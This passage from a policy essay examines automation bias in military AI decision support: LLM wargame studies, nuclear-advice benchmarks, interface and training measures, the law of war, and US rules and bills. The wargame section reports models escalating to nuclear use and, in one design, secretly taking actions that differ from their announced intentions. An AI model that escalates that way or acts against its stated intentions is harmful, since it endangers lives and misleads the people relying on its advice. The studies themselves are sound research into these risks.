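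### Judging the whole team

Pfaff proposes that armies ask whether the people, software and procedures work well together, rather than whether the model is reliable. A good team notices what matters, finds plausible explanations for it, and revises them when events contradict them. An army can test this even when a planning problem has no right answer. For example, the organisers of an exercise could change the enemy's behaviour halfway through and time how long the headquarters takes to notice.

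Such an exercise could also reveal whether people had stopped checking a reliable model, which a test of the model alone would miss.

A team adapts by trying something and seeing what happens. Pfaff compares trust in such a team to trust in one's own senses, and observes that a predator needn't catch all its prey, only enough to survive. That standard suits a long campaign with many small decisions, but a nuclear crisis may depend on one decision, with no chance to learn from it.

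### Wargames in which models decide

Without real cases to study, researchers use wargames. In most wargames with language models, the model plays a national leader and its choices take effect. The results indicate what kind of action a model tends to favour, but not whether a person would accept its advice.

The first widely discussed study was *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). Each of five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, ran eight invented nations for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

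That study had no human players for comparison. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave the same crisis near Taiwan to 214 national security experts in 48 teams, and to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which simulated such teams. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The number of such actions was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

On the remaining actions, the models were not consistently more aggressive than the experts. They were more inclined to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more inclined to let an AI weapon handle targeting. After starting with de-escalation, expert teams had a 65% chance of acting aggressively in the second round, compared with 73% to 86% for the models. The experts' figure is uncertain by about 15 percentage points, so the gap may be small.

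The discussions differed more clearly. The simulated team members rarely disagreed, even when the researchers told the models that the players must debate. Describing every member as a pacifist, or as an "aggressive sociopath", did not significantly change the actions. A commander who asked such a model to simulate a staff debate would get what looked like several opinions, with little real disagreement.

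In another early game, the humans were more aggressive than the AI. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes a Taiwan crisis game from December 2023 in which a human team and GPT-4 each played separately against people representing China. The human team threatened force and launched cyberattacks, while GPT-4 tried to limit the confrontation. China backed down against the humans, but against GPT-4 it attacked two Taiwanese-held island groups in preparation for an invasion. This was one game, and Americans played China, so it is weak evidence of how China would really behave. But it illustrates why less escalatory advice isn't necessarily better.

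### The wargames of 2025 and 2026

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), Elbaum and Panter repeated part of the experiment by Rivera and colleagues with a small model, Mistral-7B. Asking the model to consider ways to de-escalate before acting cut its average escalation score by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76. Minimizing the randomness of its answers cut the score by 48%. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models are premature.

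They tested only one model, and they did not measure whether the calmer nations achieved their aims. An instruction of fewer than 50 words more than halved the escalation, but a commander who reads only the recommendation would not know whether someone had included that instruction.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set three newer models against one another as leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games, totaling 329 turns. In each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of games. In 76%, the models reached the level of threatening a strategic attack, meaning one on the enemy's homeland.

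| Share of games in which the model reached each level | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Full-scale nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Only Gemini chose full-scale war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice because the game simulated accidents by sometimes replacing a chosen action with a more extreme one. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering.

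GPT-5.2's behaviour shows how a good record can mislead. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons only 17% of the time and lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won three quarters of those games. An army that had tested it only in games without deadlines would have thought it cautious. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

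The rules also encouraged escalation, because the side that took the more extreme action in a turn generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. The 95% figure therefore does not measure how likely an AI would be to recommend nuclear weapons in a real crisis.

League and Dawson's own games support this caution. Two nuclear powers with a border dispute avoided war when the models set their own aims, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When that side was told to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and let the models describe their moves freely instead of picking from a list, so they can't say which difference from Payne's design mattered. If the objective matters as much as they suspect, an officer who types "resolve this on our terms" into a planning tool may steer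 it towards escalation without realising it.

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) suggest that another cause is models' training on published strategy, which covers threats and resolve much more than ending a war or accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials' private doubts rarely reach the training data. Panda and Reddie add that games between models are evidence of how models behave, not how people would.

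### When the model only gives advice

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) came closer to an adviser's role by asking eight models to recommend an action in 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. Varying the country and the wording turned these into 9,514 questions, and the study put each question to every model five times.

In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers. Almost all of these were threats, and no model recommended nuclear use in 2% or more of its answers. The average rate was 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of this variation between countries may be appropriate, because countries have different nuclear policies.

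The inconsistency of the answers is harder to defend. When asked each escalation question five times, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the questions. For 24%, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in two runs out of five, a commander who asks once has a 40% chance of receiving that advice, with no sign that asking again might produce a different answer.

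Asking a model the same question several times would expose inconsistent advice, but consistency is not a sign of good judgement. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers. The study had no reference answers or human experts to compare the models with. No commander received the advice, so the study can't show whether anyone would have followed it.

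In *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) gathered experts on technology and the region to discuss an imaginary Chinese blockade of Taiwan. They offered the experts a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military actions and explain the likely consequences. The experts immediately asked how the system worked and why it made its recommendations, and they wanted to weigh its advice against that of the human experts at the table.

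This is some evidence against automatic deference, but it comes from a workshop discussion in which outside experts considered an assistant that did not exist. It does not show that leaders hesitated to act on AI recommendations, as Hill and Blair claim when they cite it. Asking questions is also easier in a workshop than when missiles may be in the air. In the drone-strike experiments, people who had to choose quickly and could not check the answer often deferred to random advice from a machine.

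Chivvis and Kavanagh also warn that officials may hesitate to contradict an AI adviser because of its reputation, especially when time is short. One expert compared having an AI in the meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table. Participants in the game described by Jaffer and Jones said afterwards that they would often have adopted GPT-4's ideas, such as evacuation plans, if their staff or an AI assistant had suggested them.

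Over-trust can also extend to the enemy's AI. If officials assume that it works as designed, they may read a malfunction as a deliberate attack. Chivvis and Kavanagh cite an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg in which people were more willing to retaliate after an enemy's AI-enabled weapon accidentally killed Americans than after an accident involving only a human operator.

### What human control of nuclear weapons leaves open

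In November 2024 the United States and China jointly stated that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some commitment of this kind, all except Israel and North Korea. These promises are valuable if governments keep them, because they rule out a machine that launches missiles by itself and preserve the chance that someone will doubt a false alarm, as Petrov did.

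But the statement covers who makes the decision, not what that person knows or believes. Suppose an AI tells a president that an attack is under way and recommends a response, and the president has a few minutes to choose. The president might approve because the system is "99.99% accurate", even though the chance of a real attack in the invented example would be only 1%. A human would still have made the decision, and both governments would have kept their word.

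Rivera and colleagues warned in 2024 that people who receive an AI's advice may come to carry it out with so little thought that the AI is effectively in charge. The AI can also influence a decision before it recommends anything. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* describes how decision-support systems affect how people frame a problem and which options they see. A president could choose freely among the options presented and never consider one that the software left out.

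A government would find it very hard to verify how much another country's leader relies on AI advice. Inspectors might in principle confirm that no computer can launch a missile, but they can't observe how carefully a president reads a briefing.

The statement also covers only the final nuclear decision, while a crisis may result from many smaller decisions. The plan to board a Chinese ship based on a chatbot's mistake involved no nuclear weapons, so a promise about launch authority would not have prevented it.

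## Which training, interface designs and rules reduce over-reliance

A measure against over-reliance should make people follow fewer of an AI's wrong recommendations without making them reject more of its right ones. A commander who ignored the AI completely would never follow its wrong advice, but would also lose all of its right advice.

How much extra rejection is tolerable depends on how good the system is. Take a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether a vehicle is a missile launcher. The measure matters only when the person's own view differs from the AI's, and in those cases it changes the share of right answers by

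gain = (1 − r) × w − r × u

An on-screen warning about AI errors can help a headquarters with a poor system but hurt one with a good system, because it may also lead people to reject correct advice. Suppose a warning reduces the share of wrong recommendations that people follow by 14 percentage points. If the AI is right in 70% of disagreements with its users, the warning does net harm once the share of right recommendations they reject rises by more than 6 points. If the AI is right in only 30% of disagreements, that limit is about 33 points.

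The formula treats both errors as equally bad. A commander who thinks a mistaken strike is ten times as bad as a missed target could accept a rejection rate up to 60 points higher in the first case.

### Deciding first and seeing the system's doubts

One simple change is to make people record their own answer before they see the AI's. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists who used an AI tool to look for abnormalities in X-rays. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were no slower, but they agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Deciding first therefore reduced reliance on the AI but did not help the radiologists tell good advice from bad.

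Having people decide before they see the AI's advice doesn't remove over-reliance. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), doctors each diagnosed 30 simulated patients. For each patient, they gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's diagnosis and stated confidence, gave a final diagnosis, learned the correct one and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

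Recording first answers also lets an army measure reliance in its own headquarters. Without that record, nobody can tell whether an analyst who approved 200 detections agreed with the AI or deferred to it.

An interface can also show how confident the system is. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested this on 30 flight instructors handling ice on a simulated aircraft. All of them knew how reliable their decision aid was overall, but half also saw its confidence change from moment to moment. That half had fewer stalls and were more likely to reverse a response that wasn't working. This is some of the best evidence for any interface measure, because the participants were professionals and the study measured whether the aircraft stalled.

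The confidence an AI displays has to match its accuracy. In one version of an experiment, Srinivasan and Thomason gave members of the public an AI that displayed an average confidence of about 72% but was right only 64% of the time. Participants saw the correct answer after every question, and this AI produced more moments of low trust than one whose confidence was accurate. A commander who never learns which plans would have worked cannot notice overconfidence this way.

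The wording of a language model's answers can also help reduce over-reliance. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people medical questions, along with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers began by expressing doubt in the first person, participants agreed with them less often and were more accurate. Impersonal phrases such as "it's not clear" had a weaker effect. In a headquarters, such phrases would reach the commander only if every summary along the way kept them.

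A confidence percentage beside a recommended course of action may do more harm than good, because it looks like the percentage beside a detection but lacks a comparable test record to support it.

### When explanations help

The evidence is mixed on whether an AI that gives reasons is easier to judge. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants and concluded that explanations often make a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate. Explanations that were too technical or too simple could strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who knew little about AI.

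The likely reason is the effort of checking. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in five maze studies with 731 participants, reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. An AI suggested which exit a maze led to. Tracing the route through a hard maze unaided takes a long time, but a highlighted path lets a person see quickly whether it runs through a wall. These explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking much easier than solving the maze alone. Higher payment for right answers also reduced it, which fits the view that people weigh the effort of checking against what they could gain.

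To check a fluent paragraph of reasons for an AI's advice, the reader has to verify each claim, which may take longer than solving the problem from the start. Most people won't do that, so the paragraph mainly makes the AI seem competent, as much when its advice is wrong as when it is right.

This suggests judging explanations in military software by whether they help an analyst find mistakes faster. Saying that "the vehicle's shape and position are consistent with a launcher" doesn't help, but marking the wheels and tube on the image and showing it next to last week's image of the same spot does. For a building on an old target list, the most useful explanation might be the date of the last human review next to a recent satellite photograph. In such a photograph, a staff officer could have seen the playground markings at the school in Minab in a few seconds.

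*Black Box Warfare* found that explanations also made Israeli military personnel less averse to AI advice, but this effect is desirable only if it is limited to good recommendations.

### Counter-arguments, questions and pauses

Srinivasan and Thomason also tried changing the display according to the user's trust. When a participant's trust was below 5 out of 10, the AI added a short explanation supporting its answer. When trust was above 8, it added one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong. They tested each change on doctors with an honest AI, and on members of the public answering science questions with an honest AI and with an overconfident one. Each group had 20 doctors or 30 members of the public.

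| What the AI added | Error it was meant to reduce | Change in that error | Change in both errors combined | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting reasons, at low trust | Rejecting right advice | Down 13% to 31% | Down 9% to 38% | Up 10% to 19% |
| Reasons against its own answer, at high trust | Following wrong advice | Down 10% to 23% | Down 19% to 36% | Up 8% to 20% |

The figures cover only the moments of low or high trust when the person and the AI disagreed. In these cases, the counter-arguments reduced both how often people followed wrong advice and the total of both errors. Giving reasons with every answer could make decisions worse. Doctors became less accurate when the AI always gave supporting reasons, and people with high trust did worse than with no help when the overconfident AI always gave reasons against its answer.

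A forced pause also reduced over-reliance among members of the public. When their trust was high, participants had to wait 10 seconds after seeing the AI's answer before they could give their own. A 10-second message that the AI was "thinking", shown when trust was low, made little difference.

An army could not simply copy this design. Participants reported their trust after every question, and Srinivasan and Thomason found no reliable way to infer it from behaviour. Officers might also overstate their trust if their general favours the system.

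The bigger difficulty is that the display responds to how much people trust the AI, regardless of how accurate it is. In these experiments, the honest AI was right 71% of the time, so a trust score of 9 was probably too high. If a detection model were right 99% of the time in familiar terrain, a score of 9 would be reasonable, and counter-arguments would mostly lead analysts to reject correct answers. It would make more sense to show counter-arguments when the system has little track record in the current conditions, for example after the weather or enemy tactics change.

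Jovchevski and colleagues propose "reflection machines", which would ask users about their reasoning before they commit to a decision, and "defeaters", which would present evidence against the AI's recommendation. The two tools suit different causes of over-reliance. A question can interrupt an analyst who is relying on the AI to save effort, while a commander who overestimates the AI probably needs the contrary evidence. The tools' effect on commanders is unknown.

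*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that made people decide before seeing the AI's advice, wait for it or ask for it. In an experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced over-reliance more than plain explanations did, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most. An army that chooses software by user ratings may therefore pick the design that reduces over-reliance least.

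Designers can also build tools that don't recommend an action. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research showing that over-reliance tends to increase when a system recommends a specific action instead of only supporting the analysis. A tool could show the enemy's likely routes, with the evidence for each, and leave the staff to decide where to put the guns. The staff would then have to spend the time that recommendations were supposed to save.

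### Training with a system that fails

Warning people that a system can fail has little effect if they have only seen it succeed. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who saw the aid make rare mistakes during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than the others. However, they still did not check everything, and the training did not remove the risk of following a wrong diagnosis.

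Omission errors are harder to reduce through training. In Skitka's study of students working alone and in pairs, training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. When a system fails to flag a problem, a trained person has no wrong instruction to doubt. Experience may not help either. Jovchevski and colleagues cite one study in which experienced pilots made more omission errors than inexperienced ones, and another in which wrong AI advice made radiologists less accurate at every level of experience.

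Training against omissions therefore probably has to make analysts check routinely, even when they don't suspect an error. They could search a random sample of images in which the system found nothing. Airports insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage so that screeners regularly have something to find and supervisors can count what they miss. A targeting staff could likewise insert images of known launchers that the model had overlooked, as long as the software removed them before any target data reached a weapon.

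Exercises can also teach too much distrust. If a system is wrong 2% of the time in service but 20% of the time in training, officers may learn to reject good advice. Instructors can reduce this risk by teaching officers the conditions in which the system tends to fail. An exercise might show officers a model's detections in clear weather and in snow, or before and after an enemy sets out decoys, and then score the officers on how often they accept wrong detections and reject correct ones.

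None of these training experiments tested commanders. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public did, but all the cadets had some military education, so the results don't show which part of it helped, if any did.

### What an organisation can add, and how long it takes

CSET recommends that people who use decision-support systems in lethal operations pass an examination for their role, and that whole units regularly renew a certificate. It also recommends that commanders decide when, where and in what circumstances staff may use a system. This last step takes few resources and deals directly with carry-over, because it makes someone ask whether a good record in one setting applies to another.

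A certificate is of little use if its test only asks for the definition of automation bias, because knowing the definition won't stop a tired analyst from accepting a wrong label. A better test would present a mix of right and wrong recommendations at operational speed, with separate pass marks for accepting the right ones and rejecting the wrong ones. The unit should repeat the test when the supplier replaces the model. Commanders would need their own version, based on briefings in which a staff officer presents an AI's mistake as a finding.

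CSET also proposes that each unit appoint an officer to record AI failures and users' mistakes, much as the services already record accidents. Near misses such as the planned boarding of the Chinese ship would be the most useful entries, because they expose a weakness before anyone dies. But a list of incidents doesn't give an error rate, so the records also need to include how often people used the system. They depend on people admitting mistakes, too, and an analyst who expects a false report to end his or her career will probably keep quiet about one that colleagues catch. American civil aviation encourages people to admit mistakes with a confidential reporting system that NASA runs, separately from the regulator that can punish pilots.

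If AI-produced text had been labeled, the commanders in the ship incident would have known that a chatbot was involved. But labels can also make people distrust accurate text. In experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain, Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated, Even if True or Human-Made*, found that an AI label made both true and false headlines seem less accurate. Labels on whole documents will also soon mean little if AI helps to write nearly all of them. Marking individual claims that no person has traced to a source would be more useful. In the ship report, the sentence about nuclear components might have been the only one marked.

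The most labour-intensive protection is to have staff reach their own view before they see the AI's. Suppose the staff and the AI are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree 68% of the time, and their shared answer will be right in 94% of those cases. The commander can then use the available time on the 32% of cases where they differ. If the staff see the AI's answer first and adopt it, they always agree, and the shared answer is right only 80% of the time.

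The time these measures take varies widely. The figures below assume 340 targets a day, roughly the US rate during the 38 days of strikes on Iran.

| Measure | Time | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Recording a first answer | No measurable increase | The veterinary radiologists |
| Pause before approval | 57 minutes a day in total | 10 seconds per target, as in the pause experiment |
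| Reading an explanation | 85 minutes a day in total | 15 seconds per target, the minimum reading time Srinivasan and Thomason set for supporting reasons |
| Certification | 16 hours a year per operator | Assumption: four hours every three months |
| Incident report | 30 minutes per incident | Assumption |
| Tracing and marking claims | 50 minutes per report | Assumption: ten claims, five minutes each |
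| Human staff plans first | Hours or days per plan | The US Army's description of planning without AI |

Of these options, only a full human staff is clearly too slow for a fast-moving battle, and it also needs far more people than a team with AI agents. An army could keep a full human staff for its most important decisions, or have staffs plan one operation in ten without AI. The second arrangement would also preserve the staffs' planning skill.

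### What the law of war requires

The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires commanders and others who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. They must also take precautions to limit harm to civilians, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. If they doubt whether a person is a civilian, they must treat that person as one. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts that commanders must take feasible precautions.

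The treaty makes no exception for software. An AI's recommendation is one piece of information, and the people who plan and approve the attack still have a duty to verify. They may rely on the recommendation, as they may rely on a staff officer's advice, if they have good reason to think it accurate in those conditions. A general claim that the system has passed its tests is weak evidence if nobody has tested it on that kind of target.

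"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. A commander who skipped the check with two hours available is therefore in a weaker position than one who had two minutes. How the rule applies is less clear when commanders create the time shortage themselves by approving hundreds of targets a day. They could have attacked fewer, so the argument that checking was impossible seems weak for any target that could have waited. The law also sets no percentage for how much uncertainty counts as doubt. If a system wrongly marks one person in ten, lawyers can disagree about whether that error rate alone creates doubt about each name.

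The law does little to deter honest over-trust. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, though some courts have accepted recklessness. A commander who sincerely believed a wrong recommendation has usually committed no crime, even if the state is responsible for the deaths. Preventing such mistakes falls mostly to military regulations.

### Why the Pentagon's directive leaves out decision support

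The main American regulation on autonomy in weapons, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets policy for autonomous and semi-autonomous functions *in weapon systems*. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks only targets an operator has selected.

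Maven fits neither description. It proposes targets, a person approves them, and an ordinary bomb strikes them. The bomb has no autonomy for the directive to restrict, and the software isn't part of the bomb. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that policymakers have neglected such systems because they assume that a tool that only shapes a decision preserves human judgement. The directive can therefore require senior review of a drone that picks its own targets without requiring it for software that picks a thousand targets for people to approve quickly.

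Ash Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons in 2012. In June 2026 President Trump ordered another revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, and called for annual reviews after that. The January 2023 version still appears to be the latest public one. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or to which weapons.

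The revision could close or widen the gap. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would add rules for decision support to the directive. One named person would be accountable for each attack that involved AI targeting, and operators would carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage. The department would keep records of the AI's reasoning and conduct a legal review of the software, as it does for new weapons. Naming one person makes it harder for everyone to assume somebody else has checked. It could also give that person a reason to follow the machine, if superiors punish a missed target more than a wrong one.

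Senator Ruben Gallego raised the opposite concern in a letter to the defence secretary a week after the memorandum. He asked how the department would limit the risks if the revision shortened testing or curtailed the judgement of commanders and operators (Gallego, 2026). His concern has some basis, because the aim of the memorandum, according to a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026), is to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff "without delay".

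Rules also work only if people follow them. A congressional watchdog reported in October 2026 that Pentagon AI projects do not always closely follow the department's existing guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

### International texts that name automation bias

The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is broader than the directive, as it applies to military AI in general, including decision-support systems. The United States launched it, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. Endorsing states agree to train people who use military AI or approve its use to understand its limits, make judgements that fit the context and "mitigate the risk of automation bias".

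This is the right aim, and it includes the commander who approves as well as the operator. But the declaration isn't legally binding, and it doesn't specify what the training should contain or how a state would know whether it had worked. The experiments on training suggest that a state could keep its promise by teaching its officers about automation bias and still see no fall in omission errors.

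Governments have also discussed over-reliance at the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva, where draft texts have included training, testing and measures to reduce automation bias among operators. But the talks concern weapons that select and attack targets, so a treaty based on those drafts might not cover a system that recommends targets to a person. A government could then avoid the rules by adding a button for a person to approve each attack, even though automation bias can lead that person to approve bad recommendations.

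### Proposals in Congress since the Iran war

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules for autonomous weapons and military AI into its draft of the annual defence bill. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), the draft would require "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase the directive already uses without clearly defining it. The draft's other requirements are more specific. People would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and the Pentagon would have to keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

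Those two kinds of record would help most against over-reliance. Investigators could use them to find out what the AI recommended, what the person saw and how often similar advice had been wrong. The draft would also have the Pentagon's testing office check that systems work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt, but the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two thirds. None of the provisions Liang describes would require anyone to measure how often human reviewers catch the AI's mistakes.

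The committee also adopted a proposal by the Democrat Mark Kelly and the Republican Tom Cotton to study how AI affects essential military skills. If the study began soon, it could record how well officers plan today, before officers who have always worked with AI reach senior rank. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a separate provision from Kelly that would keep authority over lethal force with humans. The draft also bans AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, but it does not include Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting.

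The House committee's version, also from June, is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. It would require the department to update the directive with many of the same issues in mind. A proposal from the House Armed Services Committee would create a programme to report, track and correct AI incidents, so incident reporting has support in both chambers.

Congress may pass a text that differs from both committees' versions. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is dated 8 December, six months after the committees finished, and the chambers may have changed or dropped their AI provisions in that time.

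### Can human approval mean anything at high speed?

Most of these rules depend on a person who approves each strike. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that this may not be enough to keep humans in control, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Critics argue that a person with 20 seconds cannot check the evidence behind a recommendation. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that by the time the recommendation arrives, the system has already shaped the choice by selecting what to show. Critics also object that if something goes wrong, the approval makes that person responsible for a decision he or she could hardly have made differently. On this view, requiring human approval is worse than useless, because it reassures the public without protecting anyone.

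Defenders of human approval can reply that much of the time pressure is a choice. Reviewing 340 targets a day for an hour each would take about 43 analysts on eight-hour shifts, and a force that can launch that many strikes can surely find them. Most buildings also stay in place, so analysts can review them in advance. The military could have spent an hour reviewing the school in Minab at any time in the years before the war.

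This answers the critics on fixed targets but not on fleeting ones. When a launcher will move in ten minutes, extra analysts help only if they can divide the work and finish in time. For such cases, defenders would have commanders decide in advance which kinds of target the system may propose, in which areas and hours, and how strong the evidence must be. Armed forces have long controlled air defences in roughly this way, because nobody can deliberate while a missile is in flight. The Patriot accidents show the weakness of this approach, because crews had little time to correct a bad decision the Army had made in advance.

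Commanders can also let an uncertain target go. They cannot control the pace when a missile is incoming, but if a lorry might be a launcher, they can often wait for another chance. The risk of waiting depends on what the launcher could do in the meantime. Critics of AI tend to overlook this option because they treat the pace of war as fixed, and enthusiasts because they treat every lost target as a defeat.

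An army can measure whether human approval of AI recommendations works in a particular headquarters. During an exercise at full operational speed, it could give reviewers 30 recommendations it knows to be wrong, mixed with many it knows to be right. If the reviewers stop 24 of the wrong ones and approve nearly all the right ones, their approval is a real check. If they stop only three, the army has to slow down, add reviewers or stop counting their approval as a safeguard.
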